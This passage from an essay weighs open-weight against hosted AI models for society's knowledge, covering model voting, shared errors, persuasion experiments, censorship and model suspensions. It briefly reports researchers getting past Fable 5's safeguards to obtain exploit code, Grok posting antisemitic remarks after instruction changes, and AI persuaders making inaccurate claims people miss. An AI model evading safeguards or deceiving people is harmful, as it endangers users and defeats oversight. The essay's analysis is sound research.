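| Kohli, second sentence test | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing between two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best jury of three | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The best single model was not always a closed one. In Kohli's main test it was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B.

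Somebody has to identify the best model before people can all use it, so the table does not show that they should. On Colombian law, a model picked at random would be right about 75 per cent of the time on average, and the majority answer did nearly ten points better. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models beat the majority, and identifying those four took a set of questions that legal experts had checked. Most subjects have no such test, and moral questions cannot have one.

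A vote also discards the dissenting answers, which may be the most useful thing a varied set of models produces. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7 per cent, so in about nine out of ten of its failures some model had given the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues rightly note that no voting rule could have picked those answers out, but a lawyer could have if the disagreement had prompted her to check the statute. The nine-in-ten figure overstates the benefit, because with four options and 15 models at least one will often be right by luck, and a lawyer would not have time to investigate every lone dissent. Still, several worse open models compare better with one good closed model when people can check the answers instead of only counting votes.

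Variety can also come from the evidence people give a model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings that use the same underlying model but receive different inputs. The majority vote of the three was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them alone. So people in a country that relies on one closed model can still get somewhat varied answers from it, as long as they give it different documents.

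People who use the same model share whatever it does to every document, and this can matter more than average accuracy suggests. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications. Twenty firms each ranked applicants with a model chosen at random and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. With real models, around 20 per cent received none. Journals, funders and search engines that use models to screen submissions could exclude an unusual argument in the same way, because if one editor's model rejected it, the next editor's model would probably reject it too.

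### Whether a newly published model is a new source

Nick Bostrom has warned that systems built from shared code will be alike, and published weights make sharing very easy. Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, while fine-tuning someone else's costs far less, so a long list of open models may contain only a few independent ones. For example, Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron, one of the 15 models in the Colombian test, is built on Meta's Llama 3.3.

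The evidence on how much common ancestry leads models to share errors is mixed. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, where the models are open, agreement on wrong answers was 42 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance. A shared architecture (the basic design of the network) raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer by about 7, which are modest increases beside that gap. A shared architecture often means a shared base model, though not always. After allowing for capability and type of task, Li and Hai could not tell whether models from the same family shared more errors of false acceptance than models from different families. Common ancestry is only part of the problem, because models with no known connection also share errors. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar design and similar training on human feedback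 as possible reasons.

In the Colombian test, too, models of similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same company did. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, gave answers close to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. This similarity makes it more useful as an affordable substitute for a closed model than as a check on one.

Distillation may make competing models even more alike. A model trained on another's outputs can pick up its mistakes along with its skills. If either the American or the Chinese accusations of distillation are true, some competing models are partly copies of one another. Keeping weights closed does not prevent this, since distillation needs only the outputs that a hosted service sells. How much distillation contributes to shared errors is unknown, because Spiro did not try to separate their possible causes, and neither the leaderboard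 regressions nor Li and Hai's correlations isolate the effect of distillation.

Open release does make some of this dependence easier to see. On their smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. For comparison, two Llama models with a documented common base matched on 97 per cent. A hospital that consults two hosted services as a precaution may be unable to tell whether both run the same model. If both models' weights were open, an engineer could compare them.

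Researchers can also estimate models' independence from their outputs alone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and put pairs of answers through a file compressor. If two texts compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. After Tieman and Markou removed the part of the result that character frequencies could explain, the remaining difference predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance and 1 is the maximum, model pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Differences in what the answers meant predicted almost nothing by themselves, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

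That is a correlation among existing models, so it does not prove that changing how a model writes would change which errors it makes. Even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance. Still, the correlation suggests that some new models would be much more valuable than others. A government that wanted variety would do better to pay for one model with its own data and training methods than for fifty adaptations of a popular one. It could get that benefit even if the new model were closed. Publishing the weights would let others use and check the model, but they might build on it instead of making something different.

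### The range of answers inside each model

A society could also get variety from one model that presents many claims and arguments. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this variety by giving 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their score is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A hundred equally common claims score 100, but eleven claims score only 1.7 if one makes up 90 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each.

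The scores rose over about three years in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. This counts against the common assumption that each generation of models is narrower than the last. But every model scored below a simple web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621.

GPT-5 is closed and the other three families are open-weight, so openness did not bring a wider range of claims in this test. The effect of size counts somewhat in favor of open release, because small models, which people can run on modest hardware, scored higher than large ones. Letting a model draw on web pages helped considerably more than choosing a small one, and users can do that with open or closed models. The score counts false claims as well as true ones, so small models may score higher partly because their errors are more varied.

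Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five of the countries and matched the local ones more for none. Open weights would let a university in one of those countries retrain a model on local sources without a foreign company's permission, but it is unclear whether many will do so.

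*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) examines the variety of models' correct answers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when Kirsten and colleagues asked models for a proof ten times, the models kept giving Euclid's. They also asked ten models to write about a well-known member of various professions. Together, the models named between 2 and 24 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Many people on those lists aren't well known, so it wouldn't make sense to aim for complete coverage.

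Different models favoured different names, so a reader who consulted several would see more names. She could also ask one model for alternatives. For every model tested, asking ten times for new names produced more valid names than repeating the original question ten times. The narrowness therefore comes partly from what a model offers by default, which the developer of a hosted service could change for all its users at once. A user has to know that alternatives exist before she can ask for them, which is easy with physicists but much harder with objections to a view she has always held.

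### When models learn from one another's output

Some of the text used to train new models now comes from earlier models. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to deteriorate, because it loses rare information in each round and cannot recover it. Researchers call this model collapse. If people come to depend on such models, society could suffer knowledge collapse, a lasting fall in the amount or range of what it knows.

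Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They divided text from a collection of Wikipedia articles at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its portion and then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted a fixed set of real Wikipedia text. The total amount of text and computing was the same in each case, so each of the 16 copies had only a sixteenth of the data.

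The single model did best at first because it had been trained on all the text, and it still had the best average over the first three rounds. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the best average. The single model quickly got worse, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. When Hodel and West continued one version of the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. With a model nearly three times larger and the same amount of text, 16 was already the best number after ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

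All 16 models began as copies of the same base, as many open-weight models do, but dividing them was useful because they trained on different text. Bostrom's worry about shared code is therefore weaker if the people who adapt a published model bring their own material. Using two different base models together worked better than using two copies of one. But adding more models with similar training did not prevent collapse, so a thousand fine-tunes on the same popular dataset would not help much.

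The experiment differed greatly from real conditions. Its models had 125 to 350 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Most or all of the text after the first round was machine-written, whereas real developers filter their data and people keep publishing new work, as long as they don't leave that work to AI. The test measured how well models preserved old Wikipedia articles, so it could not give credit for a discovery. The results are evidence that variety can slow the loss of knowledge when models train on each other's output, but they don't establish how many models a real society needs. The arrangement that scored worst at the start was among the better ones later, a trade-off that a comparison of today's models would miss.

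### How quickly a community should share

So far, open release has looked useful to the extent that it supplies independent AI models. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a reason to worry about sharing itself. In his model, scientists in a community choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to her, observes how well it works, and updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

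Suppose the better method happens to give poor results early on. If every scientist sees every result, they may all abandon the method at once. Nobody then produces the new results that would correct the mistake, so it becomes permanent. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the poor results spread slowly. Someone on the far side of the network keeps using the better method, and her results eventually persuade the others to return to it. The community with less communication takes longer to agree but is more often right. Kirsten and colleagues summarise Zollman's broader conclusion of 2010 as a case for transient diversity, meaning that disagreement should last long enough for people to test the alternatives and then end.

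Zollman's model gives a reason for some secrecy among developers. When one laboratory publishes a successful model and its recipe, the others can adopt the approach within weeks, and a less fashionable idea may lose its last supporters before anyone has tested it properly. Laboratories that do not know what their rivals are doing may try more things. For the public, the same result is an argument against a single closed service, because people who all get the same answer at the same time can all abandon a true but unpopular idea together. The model therefore supports separation among explorers rather than either release regime as a whole. A country could have that separation with several closed laboratories, or with many open models whose users do not all rely on the same one.

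Later work makes the result a weak basis for policy. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner ran the model with a much wider range of settings. They found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, meaning that the two methods were nearly equal, each scientist gathered little evidence, and the community was small. In other cases, full communication was about as reliable, and it was faster.

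Most questions about how to build a better AI model probably fall outside that narrow range. Developers can run large tests, the differences are often big, and thousands of researchers work on these questions, so withholding results mainly delays everyone. The case for keeping some groups apart is more plausible for questions with few investigators and slow, noisy evidence, such as the effects of a social policy over a generation. The model fits moral disputes badly, because no experiment can show which side did better. Separation also helps only if the groups eventually compare their results. If a laboratory preserves a different idea but never publishes, the rest of society cannot find out that the idea was right.

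## Who decides what a model says, and who corrects it

Several independent models can still lose most of their variety if a few companies decide which answers the models may give. The operator of a hosted model can change its answers for every user at once, so introducing a falsehood is as easy as removing one.

### Training, instructions and filters

Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer differently when people ask whether a disputed election was fair. It can fine-tune the model on examples of the answer it prefers, which takes time and may affect other answers too. It can also take a few minutes to add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions the service puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Or it can use a filter, often a smaller model called a classifier, which reads the question or the answer and either blocks it or passes the question to another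 model.

Users may not notice any of this. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used filters to send some questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, and it told users when this happened. But it deliberately weakened Fable's own answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers protested, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

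The quick reversal shows that public pressure can correct a closed developer. But the critics were reacting to Anthropic's own document, and they might have taken much longer to notice from Fable's answers alone that something was being withheld.

Publishing the weights gives much of this control to whoever runs the model.

| Method | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer can change the model for everyone | Existing copies stay the same, and anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain one |
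| Instructions | The developer sets them and can change them at any time | Whoever runs a copy writes them |
| Filters | The developer decides what to block | Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use any |

People who use a hosted copy of an open model still get a model that follows someone else's instructions, but they can switch hosts if they dislike those instructions. The original developer also keeps a good deal of influence, because whatever it trained into the weights affects everyone who uses the model without retraining it.

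### How far a conversation can move someone

Control over a model's answers matters more if models are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

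In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI instructed to persuade by giving information, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points more than the control chats did. Every group of human persuaders did worse than the AI, although the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

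| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, and the other rows pool results from all three experiments. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

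The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. These correlations between group averages don't prove that the claims did the persuading, but the experiment that limited the AI's length and speed also suggests that they did.

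Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

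Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

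A single conversation therefore gives an operator little lasting power. An assistant that people consult every day could repeat its message, but the experiments did not test whether the effect accumulates over repeated conversations. They also used paid volunteers and an AI explicitly instructed to persuade, rather than one that slightly slants its ordinary answers. Each participant heard only one side, which is closer to living with one dominant assistant than to following a public debate.

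Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier of a persuasive model could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it. If two rival campaigns rent the same model, the company that runs it can help one of them by blocking the model from arguing the other's position. Publishing the weights removes that control, but it also makes the model available to people running covert influence campaigns.

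### Mill's case for free discussion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against letting any authority decide which opinions people may hear. If a suppressed opinion is true, society loses the truth, and if it is partly true, society loses the part that the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is false, suppressing it does harm, because people understand a true belief better when they have to answer objections to it. The argument depends on human fallibility. An authority that suppresses an opinion must assume that its own judgment is right, and it removes the objections that could show that judgment is wrong.

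Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* recounts how Mill proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a voting rights bill in 1867. Parliament rejected the change, and British women didn't gain the vote for another fifty years. A well-run assistant that followed educated opinion in 1867 could easily have told its users that women were naturally unsuited to politics, and cited respectable authorities.

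The argument has a gap when applied to AI. Mill was writing about silencing people, and a model that refuses to make an argument silences nobody, since people can still find that argument in books. But if most people learn about a subject only by asking an assistant, an argument it never mentions may reach hardly anyone, even though no law forbids it.

Critics also say that falsehoods do harm before anyone can answer them, and that most people lack the time or training to weigh the arguments. Mill would have replied that suppressing a falsehood makes it harder to refute. Cosmos Institute adds that false beliefs tend to collapse eventually, though it admits that some survive for centuries. A false belief about a medicine can harm people long before it collapses. The AISI results are a further problem for Mill, since people who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones may not benefit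 from hearing more of both. But nobody in those experiments pointed out the errors, and Mill's argument depends on someone doing so.

### Koralus on nudging and inquiry

An assistant can narrow what people think without refusing to discuss anything. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) argues that AI advice could become a centralised form of nudging. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that nudging is inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus agrees that people need some defaults because they cannot think about everything. But he argues that defaults can emerge without anyone designing them for a purpose, just as many old cities took shape without a planner.

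Koralus thinks AI makes nudging more dangerous for three reasons. First, an assistant can influence almost any decision, while a pension form influences one. Second, it can nudge each person differently. If everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink, they can discuss it and object, but people who each receive a private nudge have nothing in common to object to. Third, an assistant's advice relies on a model of how the world works, and people who routinely follow that advice have fewer chances to try something else and discover that the model is wrong. Koralus regards science and markets as the great examples of decentralised learning, in which many people make their own attempts and respond to the results. He cares more about keeping that process going than about whether today's defaults are correct.

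Koralus's alternative is an assistant that, like a good philosophy tutor, raises questions a person has overlooked and leaves her to answer them. The questions are meant to help her reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which her judgement would stay the same if she considered further relevant questions. Suppose a diner in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after some thought. If a banner showing the most popular dish makes her worry about missing out and she orders that instead, the banner has moved her away from equilibrium.

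This behaviour does not require open weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could train a closed model to act like a tutor, and somebody could fine-tune an open-weight model to sell things. Koralus doesn't mention open weights. He asks for users to own their systems and control the important settings, and for development to be decentralised. He also asks for protection against unauthorised changes and against pressure from companies or governments. Yet he would let a user keep her collection of questions separately and send the computing to an outside system, as long as that system protected her privacy.

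Koralus's conclusion therefore requires a different design of assistant and some assurance that nobody will change it without the user's knowledge. A contract could provide part of that assurance by promising notice of changes and continued access to old versions. A user who holds the weights does not need this promise, so open release is a good way to meet his conditions, though not the only one.

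The tutor design also leaves the developer with more power than it first appears to. Koralus accepts that a tutor's views will guide which questions a student explores. If a billion people used one such assistant, its developer could steer them by choosing the questions, and each user would feel that she had reached her conclusion herself. Koralus proposes a marketplace where users can choose among assistants and sets of questions developed by different communities. That would reduce the developer's power, but communities that each trust their own AI might drift apart. He does not test such an assistant, so it is unknown whether people would prefer it to one that tells them the answer.

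The Cosmos Institute funded Koralus's work as well as publishing the essay on Mill, so the two are not independent endorsements of decentralised inquiry.

### The case for one accountable operator

Defenders of central governance can also argue from human fallibility. People make mistakes, often cannot recognise false claims, and have no time to investigate most of what they hear. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy persuasive AI. Somebody therefore has to take responsibility for accuracy, and one identifiable company is easier to hold responsible than thousands of people with their own copies of a model.

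The company can correct a mistake everywhere at once, as in the hospital example, and it can also notice mistakes sooner because it receives complaints from all over the world. Hospitals running their own models might each see one strange answer and dismiss it, while the operator of a shared service could see three hundred of them in a week.

A hosted service also has an owner that governments can regulate and victims can sue. If its model repeatedly generates the false claim that a particular doctor is a criminal, the doctor knows whom to sue, and a court can order a change that reaches every user. If an altered open-weight model generates the same claim, the person who altered it may be anonymous, the host may be small and have no money, and the original developer may truthfully say that it never made that version. Even if the doctor wins against one host, other copies will continue to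 generate the claim.

The case also rests on expert standards. Medical journals have specialists review papers, and they retract papers that turn out to be badly wrong. Encyclopedias require sources. Few people think readers would be better informed if false medical claims were given equal standing with true ones. An operator could similarly employ doctors to review answers about medicines and historians to review answers about wars, so that everyone benefits from knowledge only a few people have. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model at home is unlikely to arrange such reviews.

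Decentralised correction can also be slow. On X, users write Community Notes to add context to misleading posts, and a note becomes more visible if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Cosmos Institute, which favours this approach, concedes that notes can take time to appear, do not cover every post, and may never appear if raters don't agree.

This argument is strong for questions with well-established answers, such as drug doses, but weaker for disputed history, politics and morality, where the experts may share the mistake. The comparison with journals is also imperfect, because an author rejected by one journal can try another, and a retraction normally leaves a public notice explaining what was wrong. Wikipedia lets readers see earlier versions of an article, whereas the operator of a hosted model can change an answer for hundreds of millions of people without leaving any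 public record.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, Google, 2026) bases trust in AI as a source of knowledge on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. It also calls for technical systems that record where information comes from. A careful central operator might meet the competence standard better than most people who run their own copies. To meet the falsifiability standard, it would have to let outsiders see and challenge its changes. It could do this without releasing any weights, by publishing a dated list of changes to its instructions and filters, giving reasons for them, and hearing appeals.

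### Grok's instructions

Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions publicly on X. In February 2025, users discovered a line in its instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing them.

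In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

These cases support both sides. A few lines of text changed what a widely used model told the public, and xAI could undo the damage quickly because it controlled the service. But xAI had introduced the problem itself, and people noticed because the answers were so crude. A small, consistent slant in Grok's account of an election would have been harder to find.

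Publishing the instructions made later changes easier to examine. It doesn't prove that the service uses the published text, and it doesn't show changes made in training. Open weights would not have prevented the July posts, since xAI would still have written the instructions for its own service. But with open weights, outsiders could have run the model without those instructions and seen which behaviour came from the weights.

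### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there can be fully accountable to its regulator and still withhold the truth from its users. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. These differences were larger than those between questions asked in Chinese and in English, so the language of the question cannot explain most of the difference between the models.

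DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Its own app sometimes erased an answer on a sensitive subject while the user was reading it. People who ran the downloaded weights avoided that filter, but the model still refused many questions because DeepSeek had trained it to. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship, according to *Open vs. Closed: The Battle for the Future of Language Models* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on roughly 40,000 prompts about them. It called the result R1 1776.

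Comparing R1 with R1 1776 is a better controlled test than comparing Chinese models with American ones, because both versions started from the same weights. In Perplexity's own tests, the retrained model answered the sensitive questions and did about as well as before at mathematics and reasoning. The extra training therefore removed most of the refusals, though it may not have removed all of them. Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position.

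Stanley notes that developers can also censor a model by leaving material out of its original training data, which may be harder to repair. He argues that outsiders have no chance of fixing such flaws in a closed model. This slightly overstates the case, because researchers persuaded Anthropic to change Fable within a day. But Anthropic was free to agree, while DeepSeek could not have dropped its political refusals in China without breaking Chinese rules. When a government requires the censorship, being able to retrain a model without permission is much more useful than being able to complain.

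However, retraining only helps people who use the new version. Everyone who kept using DeepSeek's app still got DeepSeek's answers. Perplexity also chose which topics to correct, and another group could retrain the same weights to deny a massacre that the original model acknowledges.

### American rules on ideology

The American government has also tried to influence what models say, but as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes neutrality as not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

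Part of the order would help users of any political view, because it lets suppliers comply by disclosing their instructions, specifications and test results. It also directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where feasible. But a government that uses one of its opponents' doctrines as its example of bias is a poor judge of neutrality, and a later government could keep the same procedure and change the example.

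The order covers purchases and does not regulate what companies say to the public. A company could still find it cheaper to train one model for everybody, and then a rule written for civil servants would affect everyone's answers. It is unclear whether any company has done this. With open weights, an agency could adjust its own copy without changing anyone else's.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Governments can also remove a hosted model entirely. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*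 calls this an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company also says that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

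Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops more programming requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that this came after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

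The suspension of Fable 5 probably caused little loss to public knowledge, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. If society had relied on a single hosted model, the same order could have interrupted research, teaching and medical advice in many countries at once. People would also have had little basis for challenging it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

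If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the order could have stopped American companies from hosting the model, but copies already abroad would have kept working, and a university in Nairobi could have continued its research. But if the Amazon researchers had found a way to get truly dangerous help from Fable, nobody could have added the new filter to those copies unless the people running them cooperated.

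## Whether people go on learning and sharing what they learn

An AI model that nobody suspends or biases can still leave society knowing less if people stop working things out for themselves and sharing what they find. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI advice helps each person who takes it but can erode the shared knowledge that makes the advice useful.

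### Why good advice can reduce shared knowledge

A doctor treating a sick child needs general knowledge, such as how the disease works and which drugs treat it, and context-specific knowledge, such as the child's weight and symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because even a perfect record of the symptoms doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know what causes them.

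When the doctor works through a hard case, she learns about the child and also a little about the disease. Her reward comes from treating the child. What she learns about the disease may reach other doctors through a conversation or a published report, but her contribution is so small that she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call this kind of ignored effect on others an externality. Because of this externality, even without AI, people learn less than would be best for society.

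In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case. It does part of the doctor's work, so she puts in less effort, and her patient may be better off. But later doctors lose out because she discovers less that they could learn from. Having more general knowledge leads her to put in more effort, because an hour spent on the patient's symptoms is worth more to a doctor who understands the disease.

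Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Learning raises the stock of general knowledge from X to X + λIe. Then a change in the world, such as a new disease, adds uncertainty of Σ². Even people who knew everything today would start the next period with a precision of only 1/Σ².

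People choose their effort by comparing its cost, e^α/α, with the better chance of a correct decision. In the simplest version, where a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are right, they choose the e that solves

e^(α−1) = μ G(X) g(s + μe + τ)

G(X) is the probability that someone's estimate is close enough to the truth, and g is the slope of G. The sum in the last bracket is the precision of people's context-specific knowledge, which comes from what they know at the start (s), what they learn through effort (μe) and the AI's advice (τ). Because g falls as this sum rises, more precise advice leads to less effort.

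### The conditions for collapse

The result depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α−1), which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, any society with some general knowledge settles at a positive stock of it, though better AI advice lowers that stock. If it is above 4, a society can fall into knowledge collapse, where the stock shrinks towards zero. The threshold is 4 because, when the stock X is tiny, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Above 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so the stock keeps shrinking.

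This numerical example uses invented values of α = 1.1 (which gives an elasticity of 10), I = 100, λ = 1, μ = 10, s = 1 and Σ² = 0.25. For each precision of AI advice, solving the two equations gives the highest steady level of the stock. Welfare is the probability of getting both parts of the decision right, minus the disutility of effort.

| AI precision (τ) | Effort per person | General stock (X) | General part right | Context part right | Welfare |
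|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 | 3.18 | 93% | 86% | 0.709 |
| 0.8 | 0.051 | 2.63 | 90% | 87% | 0.746 |
| 1.2 | 0.016 | 1.84 | 82% | 88% | 0.713 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 87% | 0 |

Without AI, learning raises the stock of general knowledge from 3.18 to about 15.5 in each period, and changes in the world bring it back to 3.18. Modest AI advice raises welfare because people get good answers with less work. Once AI precision passes about 0.8, the loss of general knowledge outweighs that gain. At about 1.28, the positive steady state disappears. If AI precision jumped from 0 to 1.5, the stock would fall to 2.03, 1.55 and 1.26 over the next three periods and continue towards zero. People would still know their own circumstances well but could no longer do anything useful with that knowledge.

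Even below the threshold, the outcome depends on a society's starting stock. At a precision of 1.2, a society that starts with a stock above about 0.64 reaches the good outcome in the table, and one that starts with less collapses.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more precise, even where the elasticity is too low for the collapse trap. They also prove that enlarging the pool of people who share what they learn always raises welfare at the high-knowledge steady state. In the example, increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 raises the collapse threshold from 1.28 to about 1.68, but for very large pools the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. For a society at risk of collapse, the best policy they find is for a regulator to suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limit the advice's precision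 by adding noise.

### How far to trust the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. An elasticity above 4 means that people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls slightly. Doctors and engineers probably do not, because they face licensing rules, lawsuits and colleagues' opinions. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that required years of medical training make effort less elastic. Someone looking up a spreadsheet formula has no such reason to keep learning.

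The model also leaves out teaching between generations. Each period brings a new group of identical people who inherit the pooled knowledge but never meet their elders. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change the results on stability. Older people who still remember how to do something could plausibly slow a collapse, but only for a while if nobody learned from them.

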